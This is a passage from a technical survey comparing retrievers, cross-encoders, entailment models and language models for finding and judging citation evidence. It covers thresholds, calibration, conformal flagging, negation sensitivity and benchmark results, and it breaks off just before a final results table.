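The entailment model is a 355-million-parameter version of RoBERTa trained on DocNLI, a dataset of paragraph-length pairs, so it can evaluate several sentences together. The search adds one sentence at a time because a 130-sentence document has 2^130 possible combinations of sentences, too many to test.

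ADiOSAA also has an entailment threshold of 0.5. Its designers chose both settings on Verifiability's development data. If the first sentence must reach 0.5, no fact can receive more than two sentences, because the second must raise the probability above 0.8 and a third would have to raise it above 1.1, which is impossible.

The rule suits facts whose evidence is spread over two sentences, such as "Cars first crossed the span in 1932" and another that identifies the span. It works less well for collecting every sentence that supports a fact. If a near copy of the fact already scores 0.95, adding a paraphrase can raise the score by at most 0.05, so the program stops without it.

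The table shows some of the results on Verifiability.

| System | Precision at 1 | Precision at 2 | Precision at 4 | F1 at 1 | F1 at 2 | F1 at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.669 | 0.443 | 0.270 | 0.567 | 0.499 | 0.369 |
| MonoT5 | 0.698 | 0.466 | 0.284 | 0.593 | 0.522 | 0.389 |
| ADiOSAA | 0.545 | 0.484 | 0.476 | 0.459 | 0.487 | 0.499 |
| ADiOSAA without splitting | 0.473 | 0.445 | 0.442 | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.411 |
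| ADiOSAA without the stopping rule | 0.375 | 0.280 | 0.256 | 0.317 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

Much of the retrievers' fall in precision follows from the number of sentences they return. An answer sentence had 1.60 supporting sentences on average, so a program that always returns four can't have a precision much above 0.40, even with a perfect ranking. ADiOSAA exceeded that limit because it often returned fewer than four.

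With a cut-off of one sentence, ADiOSAA did worse than the retrievers, and MonoT5's F1 of 0.593 was higher than ADiOSAA's at any cut-off. For data like this, a designer would do better to use MonoT5 and accept only its first choice. ADiOSAA has the advantage at four sentences because it can stop early and the retrievers can't. A fairer test would give MonoT5 a tuned threshold or its own stopping rule, which the paper does not try.

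Splitting and the stopping rule both seem to help, but the effect of the stopping rule is hard to isolate. In a further test without splitting, removing the rule lowered precision at one sentence from 0.473 to 0.269, although the program selects the same first sentence with or without the rule. Something else probably differed between the two versions, perhaps the use of the 0.5 threshold. Splitting with ChatGPT also introduced errors, including the useless fact "Ronnie Van Zant was born" and a claim, absent from the answer, that the Beer Store was founded in Ontario.

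The paper's other dataset, Hagrid, has fewer than three passages per question on average, so a cut-off at four returns nearly all of them. At that cut-off, all three retrievers had a precision of about 0.68 and a recall of 0.99. ADiOSAA's precision was 0.848 and its recall was 0.817. MonoT5 with a cut-off at one passage again had the best F1, 0.864, compared with 0.801 for ADiOSAA at four.

### The threshold hidden in a prompt

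Language models avoid part of the problem because they can return an empty list. But the two-sentence limit in Ramu and colleagues' prompt is a top-k cut-off, and its request for "only highly relevant sentences" acts as a threshold. Deleting "highly" would probably make the model return more sentences, but a designer would have to test how many.

Goo and colleagues provide evidence that verdicts contain such thresholds. On 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages, GPT-4o accepted 46% of the supported claims and rejected 92% of the unsupported ones. AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check attribution, accepted 90% and rejected 54%. The two models ranked the pairs about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.88, so they differed mainly in how much support they required to accept a claim.

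*Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of changing the threshold. Four models used metadata to score 1,047 items for possible inclusion in a video dataset, and a threshold of 0.5 matched each model's own decision to keep or discard an item. Replacing GPT-5.2's own decisions with a tuned threshold raised precision from 0.199 to 0.285 and cut recall from 0.838 to 0.526. Precision also rose and recall fell for the other three models, so all four models' own decisions had favoured recall. Choosing videos is a different task from checking citations, and GPT-4o showed the opposite tendency when Goo and colleagues tested it on citations. A designer can't tell whether a model's verdicts will be too strict or too lenient without testing it on the task.

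### Tuning and calibration

The most direct remedy is to label a sample of citations from the system being checked and choose the threshold whose errors do the least total harm. Users of commercial grounding checks with adjustable thresholds should do the same, because a default setting can't reflect how harmful errors are in every customer's documents.

Calibration converts scores to a scale with a known meaning. Tacheny did this with human similarity ratings. One of the conversions is

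calibrated score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × cosine + b))

with a and b fitted separately for each embedding model. The curve always rises, so it never changes the order of two pairs. Before calibration, the share of pairs above 0.8 that people had also rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29% to 73% across the six models. With this curve, it ranged from 80% to 85%.

Calibrated scores measure whatever the ratings used to fit them measured. On two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, the calibrated scores no longer matched the human ones. An attributor would therefore need to be calibrated on support labels, because calibrating it on similarity ratings would make its scores measure similarity rather than support.

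Calibration also can't fix a poor ranking. *BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) estimated whether a language model could answer a question correctly with the evidence found so far. Across six question sets, the median raw score differed by as much as 0.352, and calibrating on one of the sets reduced the largest difference to 0.048. But when the evidence came from web snippets instead of Wikipedia, the average AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.651. No threshold can correctly separate the unanswerable cases that ranked above answerable ones.

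### A guaranteed catch rate

Conformal methods choose a threshold that will catch a stated share of bad citations. Goo and colleagues take n citations that people have labelled as unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest. The program then flags any new citation that scores no higher than number k in the list, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and α is the share of unsupported citations that may slip through. With 200 labelled citations and an α of 0.1, k is 181. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 201 places among theirs. The chance of flagging it is therefore at least 181 ÷ 201, or just over 90%. Adding 1 to n matters most for small samples. With 25 labelled citations, an uncorrected threshold caught 85% of unsupported citations instead of the intended 90%, and the corrected one caught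 92%.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible samples, and it fails if the new citations are harder to judge than those used for calibration. Goo and colleagues first calibrated on easy cases, pairing each claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper. The resulting threshold, 0.42, caught 90% of similar cases but only 37% of 71 claims whose evidence was on topic but did not support them. Catching 90% of the harder cases took a threshold of 0.83, which flagged about 46% of the citations in real output. Flagging fewer citations without missing more bad ones would require a verifier that better separates good citations from bad ones.

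Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the target system, but that may not be enough, because their test of sample size counted only unsupported citations. If 10% of a system's citations are unsupported, finding 200 of them means labelling about 2,000 citations at random. Labelling only flagged citations is quicker, but it misses unsupported citations that scored above the old threshold, which would make the new threshold too low.

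### Leaving some cases undecided

A program can use two thresholds, accepting citations that score above the upper one, rejecting those below the lower one and sending the rest to a person. It can also look for better evidence before deciding. Pu's system searches again only if it estimates at least a 10% chance that another search will make the question answerable. Otherwise it answers with what it has or abstains.

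Goo and colleagues' system uses BM25 to propose a replacement citation from the other passages the agent retrieved, and it changes the citation only if its verifier accepts the replacement. In real output, most of the citations the system correctly flagged had no supporting passage among those available, so a person still had to review them.

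## Finding the supporting sentences: retrievers and language models compared

Ramu and colleagues write that language models attribute more accurately than retrievers because language models consider the question. Their experiment did not test that explanation, and its scores leave it doubtful that the language models were more accurate.

### MonoT5 and GPT-4 on the same answers

The table gives precision, recall and F1 for coarse claims, which GPT-4 had written with the question in view.

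| Attributor | Verifiability: precision | Recall | F1 | QASPER: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoT5, top 1 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| MonoT5, top 2 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| MonoT5, top 4 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| BM25, top 4 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

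MonoT5 has a higher F1 than GPT-4 at every cut-off on both datasets, but the largest gap, 0.62 for MonoT5 against 0.42 for GPT-4, mostly reflects how many sentences each system returned. Recall divided by precision gives the number of sentences returned per supporting sentence in the data, provided that both figures come from pooled counts. On Verifiability, this ratio is about 2.7 for GPT-4, 2.5 for MonoT5 with a cut-off of four, and 0.75 for MonoT5 with a cut-off of one. The fair comparison is therefore with the cut-off of four, where the two systems are nearly tied, with slightly higher recall for GPT-4 and slightly higher precision for MonoT5.

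Ramu and colleagues scored every sentence that GPT-4 returned. GPT-4's prompt asked for the most relevant sentence first, so they could have scored only the first sentence in each list and compared it with MonoT5's first choice.

The results for whole answer sentences are harder to reconcile with the claim about the question. On QASPER, GPT-4 had the question in its prompt and reached an F1 of 0.16. MonoT5 searched with only the answer sentence and reached 0.31 with a cut-off of two, which gave about as many sentences as GPT-4 returned. Having the question did not make up for whatever else lowered GPT-4's score.

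One possible cause of GPT-4's low recall on QASPER is BM25's shortlist of 100 sentences, which limited GPT-4 but not MonoT5. On Verifiability, the shortlist probably didn't lower GPT-4's recall much, since it was still the highest in the table. On QASPER, the shortlist left out most of the text. Ramu and colleagues don't report how many supporting sentences it contained, so we can't tell how much it lowered GPT-4's recall.

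They illustrate their claim with an answer about painting cast iron. One sentence of it recommends an oil-based primer, which creates a smooth surface and helps the paint adhere. Annotators had marked two supporting sentences. MonoT5's top two were both wrong, and one was about wiping the metal with a damp rag. GPT-4 returned both of the marked sentences and one extra. It clearly did better here, but the question was just "paint cast iron", and the answer sentence already began with "To paint cast iron". The question added almost nothing, so the advantage must have come from GPT-4's better reading of the sentences. (The third sentence also broke the prompt's limit of two, perhaps because the sample output in the prompt lists three.)

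### When every system has the question

*On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2025) compares the embedding retriever E5, which accepted sentences whose cosine similarity was above a tuned threshold, with language models that chose sentences directly. Every system received both the question and the answer. SQuAD's questions are about single passages, HotpotQA's require facts from several, and QuAC and CoQA contain conversations. For this test, a language model rewrote the conversational questions so that each made sense alone. The table shows F1 as a percentage.

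| Attributor | SQuAD | HotpotQA | QuAC | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 50.9 | 19.1 | 69.1 | 24.4 |
| Llama 1B | 46.7 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| Llama 8B | 82.6 | 51.0 | 75.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama 70B | 95.5 | 52.5 | 88.7 | 79.8 |

E5 beat the smallest Llama and lost to the two larger ones on all four datasets. Access to the question can't by itself explain a gap between systems that all had it. Size seems to matter more, though a larger model may also make better use of the question.

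E5's threshold probably made the gap look wider than it is. On SQuAD, E5 had a precision of 38.1% and a recall of 76.5%, so it accepted many sentences that weren't evidence. On CoQA, its precision was 61.1% and its recall only 15.2%, so it rejected most of the evidence. Selecting only the top-ranked sentence might have worked better on SQuAD, where one sentence usually contains the answer. Radevski and colleagues did not test BM25 or a cross-encoder, so the result applies to one embedding retriever with one decision rule.

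The language models also had an easier task than the one Ramu and colleagues set. About one sentence in five in a SQuAD passage supported the answer (sentences picked at random had a precision of 19.8%), compared with closer to one in a hundred in the web pages of Verifiability. A model that can find the supporting sentence among five may still miss it among a hundred.

### The design of CiteControl

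A system that answers a question wrongly can't cite good evidence for its answer, and most benchmarks count this as a citation error. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) introduces the CiteControl benchmark to separate wrong answers from citation errors. Each question comes with about 20 source documents, most of them distractors, and both the right answer and the complete evidence are known. The citations can therefore be scored without an LLM judge, whose errors could affect the scores.

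The four datasets differ in how the answer relates to the evidence.

| Dataset | What the question requires | Evidence documents, on average | Is the answer stated word for word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | a fact from one document | 1 | yes |
| BoolQ-M | a yes or no based on one document | 1 | no |
| MuSiQue | a chain of two to four facts | 2.4 | only in the last document of the chain |
| NeoQA | two linked facts, or the time between two events | 1.9 | for linked facts, in one of the two documents |

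In one example of a chain, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A complete citation must include both documents, but only the second contains the answer. For BoolQ-M, Buchmann and Gurevych replaced real names with invented ones so that models could not answer from memory.

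The score is recall at k, where k is one more than the number of evidence documents. For a question with two evidence documents, it is the share of them that appear among the first three citations. The main results use only questions the model answered correctly, but Buchmann and Gurevych also report recall on all questions.

CiteControl tested 18 language models, which wrote the answer and its citations in one step. Saxena and colleagues call this generation-time citation, as opposed to post-hoc citation. The retrievers were BM25 and Dragon, an embedding retriever that compares vectors by dot product, and both searched with the question joined to the correct answer. The language models had to find the answer themselves, while the retrievers were given it, so the comparison doesn't measure how well a language model finds evidence for a finished answer.

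### Recall on one document and on several

The table gives recall in percent. The retriever row shows Dragon everywhere except NeoQA, where BM25 did better.

| System | RepliQA, all questions | BoolQ-M, all questions | MuSiQue, all questions | MuSiQue, correct answers only | NeoQA, all questions | NeoQA, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better retriever | 99.4 | 100 | 70.4 | – | 70.8 | – |
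| GPT-5.2 | 99.5 | 100 | 80.2 | 87.0 | 92.8 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.0 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.7 | 99.8 | 62.5 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.0 | 98.4 | 41.1 | 49.1 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

When a single document holds the evidence, Dragon does as well as the largest language models and far better than the smallest. A designer who needs citations for simple factual answers gains little recall by using a large model instead of Dragon.

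On MuSiQue, GPT-5.2's recall was 87.0% on the questions it answered correctly, while Dragon's was 70.4% on all questions. Part of this gap probably arises because the questions GPT-5.2 answered correctly are easier. On the questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly, Dragon's recall was 73.8%, only about two points below Qwen's. Across all questions, GPT-5.2 led Dragon by 9.8 points despite a disadvantage, since it got about a third of the answers wrong while Dragon had the right answer every time. Of the other 17 models, only GPT-5-mini also beat Dragon across all MuSiQue questions.

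The scoring also favours the retrievers. They return k documents for every question, so they always cite one more than they need. When a question has one evidence document, Dragon's second citation must be wrong, but recall doesn't penalise it. A language model chooses how many documents to cite, and most cite too few. GPT-5.2 left out some evidence for 504 of the MuSiQue questions it answered correctly, about 30% of them. In those cases it cited one document too few on average, and 88.8% of its citations were right.

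Larger models did not always cite better either. Llama 3.3 70B had lower recall on MuSiQue than Llama 3.1 8B, both across all questions and among correct answers only.

### How the question helps a retriever

Language models tended to cite the document that states the answer and leave out the earlier ones in the chain. In the Kinshasa example, such a model would cite the report of the coup but not the document that names the capital. The retrievers missed less of the early evidence, which Buchmann and Gurevych attribute to the search query including the question. On MuSiQue, the last document in the chain contains 97% of the answer's words, while each earlier document contains only 7% to 12%. Each document in the chain contains 36% to 46% of the question's words.

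A retriever can therefore use the question too, which weakens the contrast that Ramu and colleagues draw. The question helps most when the answer is short. MuSiQue answers average 2.3 words and BoolQ-M answers are only "yes" or "no", so searching with the answer alone would almost always fail. The question adds less when the answer is a full sentence that names its subject.

### Combining citation methods

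Since models and retrievers missed different documents, Buchmann and Gurevych combined them in a system called Citention. It gives each document a score from each method and adds the scores up, with weights learned from labelled examples:

combined score = w1 × score1 + w2 × score2 + … + b

The scores come from three kinds of method:

- The model's own citations. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the citation. If a citation has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0, its score is the cube root of 0.54, or 0.81. A document that the model did not cite scores 0.
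- The retrievers, BM25 and Dragon.
- The model's attention weights. For each attention head, one of the many parts of the model that compute such weights, the program adds up the attention that the answer's tokens pay to the document's tokens. It then averages the heads. One version treats all heads equally, another uses only the 16 or 32 that best pick out relevant documents, and a third learns a weight for each head from how the answer's probability changes when documents are removed.

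The table shows recall on the MuSiQue questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Own citations | Dragon | Own citations and both retrievers | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.1 | 71.3 | 67.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 71.8 | 77.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 74.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1 | 73.8 | 84.6 | 85.4 |

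For Qwen3-32B, adding the retrievers raised recall by 8.5 points, although neither retriever beat the model alone. Adding attention as well raised recall by less than another point, so people who use commercial models may lose little when the provider doesn't give access to attention weights, as is usually the case.

Some of the gain may come from the number of citations rather than their ranking. A model that stops after one document misses the other two, while the combined system always returns k documents. Buchmann and Gurevych did not test a version that only made the model cite more documents. Recall also does not penalize wrong citations.

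The combination was less successful on QASPER, where answers are longer and the system cites two paragraphs. With Llama 3.1 8B, the MiniCheck program accepted 46.3% of answers as supported by the model's own citations, 65.1% by the combined citations, and 67.9% by citations from the best attention method alone. Buchmann and Gurevych point out that the weights are the same for every question, although some methods suit yes-or-no questions and others suit answers copied from the text.

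### Training small attributors on synthetic data

Llama 1B did poorly in the comparison by Radevski and colleagues, but the same model became one of the best attributors in it after training. They created about a million examples with a method called SynQA, which starts from the evidence:

1. The program picks sentences from a Wikipedia article, or follows links to connect sentences from different articles.
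2. Llama 70B writes a question and an answer that those sentences fully support.
3. The program adds up to three similar articles as distractors.

Because the evidence comes first, the correct sentences are already known and no model has to find them. For comparison, Radevski and colleagues built training data the usual way, by having language models vote on the evidence for existing questions and answers. The table shows F1 for Llama 1B after training on each kind of data.

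| Training data | SQuAD | HotpotQA | QuAC | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| Evidence chosen by models | 93.0 | 54.3 | 75.9 | 62.3 |
| SynQA | 96.1 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 74.8 |
| Human labels from SQuAD and HotpotQA | 98.3 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 74.8 |

After training on SynQA, the small model beat the untrained Llama 70B on every dataset except CoQA. The difference was largest on HotpotQA, where Llama 70B had high precision but a recall of only 37.5% because it cited too little, a problem CiteControl also shows. Training raised the small model's recall to 69.4%, and its precision was no lower than Llama 70B's.

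Training on human labels gave even better results on the datasets the labels came from, but not on the others. When the conversational questions kept their original wording, with references to earlier turns, the model trained on human labels scored 69.0 on QuAC and the SynQA model scored 91.3. SynQA includes conversations and the human-labelled sets don't, so the gap may be due more to the match between training data and task than to any general advantage of synthetic data.

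Radevski and colleagues also asked 12 people to check answers with and without highlighted evidence. Participants took 149 seconds per answer and judged 86.4% correctly with SynQA's highlights, compared with 172 seconds and 84.1% without highlights. The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much in a group of 12. Highlights from the untrained Llama 1B lowered accuracy to 77.3%, which suggests that highlights from a poor attributor may be less useful than no highlights.

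### Cross-encoders, and a legal exception

MonoT5, a cross-encoder trained only on relevance labels, can compete with GPT-4 on Verifiability and QASPER. *Improving Context-Attribution with Semi-Supervised Cross-Encoders* (Oro, 2025) supports this finding with results on four collections, one of them a private set of legal texts. Cross-encoders were a valid alternative to language models for finding evidence for a whole answer. With tuned settings, a cross-encoder performed about as well as proprietary language models on both whole answers and single sentences. Training on synthetic data alone improved small cross-encoders further.

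Ranking by similarity can also fail badly. In *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, Elganayni and Saleh (2026) studied passages that a retriever had already found for questions about European human rights law. Ranking these passages by similarity surfaced expert-cited paragraphs less often than picking at random. The passages were all close to the question in meaning, so similarity did little to distinguish them.

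Elganayni and Saleh then trained a small cross-encoder on a different signal. They removed passages one at a time or in groups, measured how much the model's answer changed, and taught the cross-encoder to predict that influence. When they used it to reorder the passages before the model wrote its answer, citations improved for both language models they tested. They attribute the gain to the training signal, not the architecture. However, the signal measures only influence, and a passage can influence an answer without supporting it.

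## Judging a given citation: similarity scores and language models compared

An attributor that judges a citation gets one claim and one piece of evidence, with no other candidates to rank. If an answer says that the Alden Bridge opened in 1932 and cites "The Alden Bridge did not open in 1932 as planned", the attributor should reject the citation. But the contradiction again has a higher word overlap with the claim than the paraphrase "Cars first crossed the span in 1932" does. Jaccard similarity, a common measure of overlap, is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. It is 0.45 for the contradiction (5 words out of 11) and 0.30 for the paraphrase (3 out of 10), so any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the contradiction.

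Embeddings, cross-encoders and language models can use more information than shared words. Researchers have tested them by changing a word or two in a text and checking whether the score changes.

### Changing a single detail

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) contains 2,556 pairs of documents that differ in a negation and little else. In one pair, the first document states that steel replaced nickel in coins everywhere "except in the United States and Canada", while the second states that it did so "throughout" both countries. For each document, crowd workers wrote a question that only that document answers. A system gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both questions.

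Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right. A system that ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both questions, so it gets one question right but no credit for the pair. Three people who each tried ten pairs made no mistakes.

Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models.

| System | Kind | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
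| TF-IDF | word matching | 2.0% |
| Dragon | embedding retriever | 6.8% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | embedding retriever | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | embedding retriever | 39.0% |
| MonoT5, 223 million parameters | cross-encoder | 34.9% |
| MonoT5, 2.85 billion parameters | cross-encoder | 50.6% |
| Jina reranker v2 | cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | prompted language model | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | prompted language model | 70.1% |
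| o3-mini | prompted language model | 77.3% |

TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25, did badly by design, because the question writers could not use a word that occurred in only one of the two documents. Dragon's 6.8% is more informative. It means that Dragon nearly always ranked the same document first, not that it ranked the wrong one first.

The type of model doesn't by itself determine how well it handles negation. GritLM compares single vectors and still beat the smaller MonoT5, so a vector can carry some information about negation. The Jina reranker beat a MonoT5 ten times its size, and van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that it had more or better training data on negation. When they trained the smaller MonoT5 on NevIR's own examples, its score doubled to about 71%, though its ordinary ranking quality fell somewhat. That supports the view that MonoT5 is weak on negation because of the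 relevance labels it was trained on, not its architecture.

Changes to numbers and obligations can be harder to detect with embeddings than negation is. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a program that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and flags the pair if the cosine similarity of their embeddings falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and the similarity was 0.96.

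Lowering or raising the threshold would not have helped. On a separately written test set, the AUROC was 0.44 for negations, 0.13 for changes such as "must" to "should", and 0.07 for changed quantities. An AUROC that low means that the altered instructions nearly always scored as more similar to the original than the faithful rewrites did. (The test set had only 30 altered instructions and 10 faithful ones, so the figures for each type are rough.)

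The faithful rewrites scored lower than the reversals because people tend to reverse an instruction by changing one word and to rephrase it by changing most of them. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal had a Jaccard similarity of 0.72 with the original, and a full rewording had 0.06. To separate wording from meaning, Frias built a second test in which reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original. The two best embedding models reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 on this test, while the model in the audited program stayed near chance. The test had only ten examples of each kind for each task, all from one project, but the result is evidence against the common claim that embeddings can't represent negation at all.

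Negation can even raise a similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between two long sentences about research grants that differ by two words, and 0.98 after one of the sentences is negated.

### Scoring one passage at a time

The language models in the NevIR table saw both documents side by side, which makes the difference between the documents easy to spot, but a citation judge usually sees only one. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models score NevIR passages separately. The cross-encoder BGE returned a continuous score, while the language model Qwen3-14B returned a grade from 0 to 4, where 1 means that the passage contradicts a condition in the question and 4 means that it explicitly satisfies the condition.

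BGE gave the right passage a higher score than the other for 70.0% of 2,736 questions, and Qwen did so for 64.8%. But Qwen gave both passages the same grade for 777 questions, and 23 more lacked a usable grade. On the remaining 1,936 questions, it graded the right passage higher about 92% of the time. Qwen therefore either detected the negation and usually handled it correctly, or did not detect it.

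In a related test, Qwen graded the top 20 passages for each question, and most of the ties were at the highest grade. A citation judge using those grades would accept both a passage and its negation. Some of the ties may be correct, however. When Bian and colleagues reviewed 76 questions by hand, they judged 19 to be ties, although the official labels mark one passage as better in every case.

### Errors that language models make themselves

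A deliberate negation may not resemble the errors in generated answers. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) compared detectors of hallucinations, which are statements in an answer that its source doesn't support. The table shows results on HaluEval, a collection of ChatGPT's errors. The comparison is fair for every row except the last, because the thresholds were set to catch about 95% of the hallucinated answers.

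| Detector | Hallucinated answers caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BGE embeddings | 94.3% | 100% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
| BGE reranker (cross-encoder) | 94.9% | 99% |
| Two entailment models combined | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.0% | 7% |

GPT-4o-mini gave plain verdicts with no threshold to adjust, and it caught 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that a similarity score set to catch the same share would wrongly flag about 78% of faithful answers, so GPT-4o-mini does better at the same detection rate.

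The similarity scores did worse than chance, though, flagging a larger share of the faithful answers than of the hallucinated ones. The two groups in HaluEval may differ in something other than support, perhaps length or phrasing, that affects the scores.

Sinha also made artificial errors by swapping answers between questions. A score that combined embeddings, entailment and token similarity caught 96% of these without flagging any faithful answers. Swapped answers are an easy test, like the unrelated passages that Goo and colleagues first used for calibration, and they show little about how a checker handles an answer that stays on topic but gets a detail wrong.

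### The design of the audit by Ding and colleagues

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, ran the same eight scorers on several datasets with human support labels:

- Word overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity.
- Cosine similarity from two embedding models, MiniLM and MPNet.
- A fixed blend of word overlap (47%) and MiniLM's cosine (53%).
- BERTScore, which computes a vector for every token, matches each token with the closest one in the other text and averages the similarities.
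- Two entailment models, one trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, and one whose training included FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.
- MiniCheck, the program trained to check claims against documents.

Four of the datasets come from Li and colleagues' AttributionBench and contain 1,610 claims in total, half of them supported. AttributedQA has short answers to search questions, LFQA has paragraph-length answers, Stanford-GenSearch has the output of generative search engines, and ExpertQA has answers to specialists' questions. Ding and colleagues added 2,150 claims from HAGRID, another set of long answers, and 4,000 from VitaminC, whose short claims differ from one another by small edits.

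Each scorer received a claim and its evidence, and the group computed the AUROC against the human labels. (They also tested whether scorers can find the passage a sentence came from, but kept those results apart because the labels there mark relevance or origin instead of support.)

| Dataset | Word overlap, embeddings and blend | BERTScore | MNLI model | FEVER model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
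| VitaminC | 0.61–0.63 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| AttributedQA | 0.63–0.81 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA | 0.74–0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.78–0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54–0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID | 0.72–0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The VitaminC results resemble those of the negation tests. An edit that makes a claim false leaves most of its words in place, so similarity scores separate supported from unsupported claims only slightly better than guessing. The entailment models do far better. The MNLI model's 0.81 is more reliable than the FEVER model's result, because VitaminC overlaps with FEVER, which may have given the FEVER model an advantage.

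### The reversal between AttributedQA and LFQA

The MNLI model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA and the worst on the long answers of LFQA, where it did little better than guessing. BERTScore went from second-worst to best. Of the 28 pairs of scorers, 23 changed order between the two datasets. Difficulty alone wouldn't explain this, because a harder dataset would lower all the scores but leave their order roughly the same.

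LFQA has only 168 claims, but the 0.38 gap between BERTScore and the MNLI model is too large to be chance (95% interval 0.24 to 0.50). The gap between BERTScore and MiniCheck could be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues looked for the cause of the MNLI model's poor result on LFQA and ruled out the simplest explanations. Long answers can't be the whole explanation, because HAGRID also has them and the MNLI model scored highest there. Entailment training in general can't be either, since MiniCheck still did well on LFQA. Doubling the MNLI model's input limit from 256 to 512 tokens left its score at 0.53.

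Evidence length can explain at most part of why the MNLI model does better on some datasets than others. LFQA's evidence averages 321 words and 14 sentences, compared with 103 words and 4 sentences for AttributedQA, and an entailment model trained on single sentences may struggle to combine facts from many. But when Ding and colleagues compared only evidence of 89 to 180 words, the MNLI model still scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA. Within LFQA, its AUROC was only 0.06 higher on short evidence than on long.

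LFQA and VitaminC may also contain different kinds of unsupported claims, though the audit did not test this. If most unsupported claims in LFQA concern things the evidence never mentions, low similarity is a good warning sign. In VitaminC, the evidence covers the same subject but contradicts a detail of the claim, so similarity stays high.

### Choosing a scorer without labels

Ding and colleagues also tried to predict the best scorer for an AttributionBench dataset from results on the other three. The scorer with the best average on those three had an AUROC 0.172 below that of the best scorer for the dataset. Always using MiniCheck narrowed the gap to 0.044. On eight further datasets, four different scorers came first, and the MNLI model's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.95. MiniCheck came first on four of the eight, so it is a sensible default for someone with no labels.

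In a supplementary test, a small relevance model, a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, averaged 0.78, slightly above MiniCheck's 0.77. It scored 0.87 on AttributedQA, 0.85 on LFQA, 0.84 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.58 on ExpertQA. Ding and colleagues give this result little attention, but it is surprising because the model, like MonoT5, was not trained to judge support. A high relevance score is clearly evidence of support in ordinary answers, even though relevance models often miss negations.

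The two findings are consistent if contradictions are rare. In *Generating Long-Form Answers to Biomedical Questions*, Bakker and Kamps report human judgments of citations from five systems in a 2025 evaluation of medical answers. Between 1% and 5% of each system's citations contradicted the statement they were attached to. A checker could miss all of these contradictions and lose little in AUROC, even though they may be the errors that matter most to a patient. In the system with the best citations, 92.4% supported the statement and 3.5% contradicted it, so nearly half of its bad citations were contradictions if each citation got only one label.

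Word overlap also barely distinguishes supporting from refuting evidence in SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts. Goo and colleagues found that both kinds of passage shared few words with the claim, with Jaccard similarities of 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones. AttrScore-3B, the small model trained on attribution, gave supporting passages an average score of 0.83 and refuting passages 0.50.

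### The language model in the same audit

Ding and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 rate support from 0 to 1 for 120 claims from each AttributionBench dataset, half of them supported. Claude returned a usable score for 408 of the 480 claims. The table shows its AUROC on the claims it scored, its AUROC on all claims with missing scores set to 0.5, and the best result among the eight automatic scorers.

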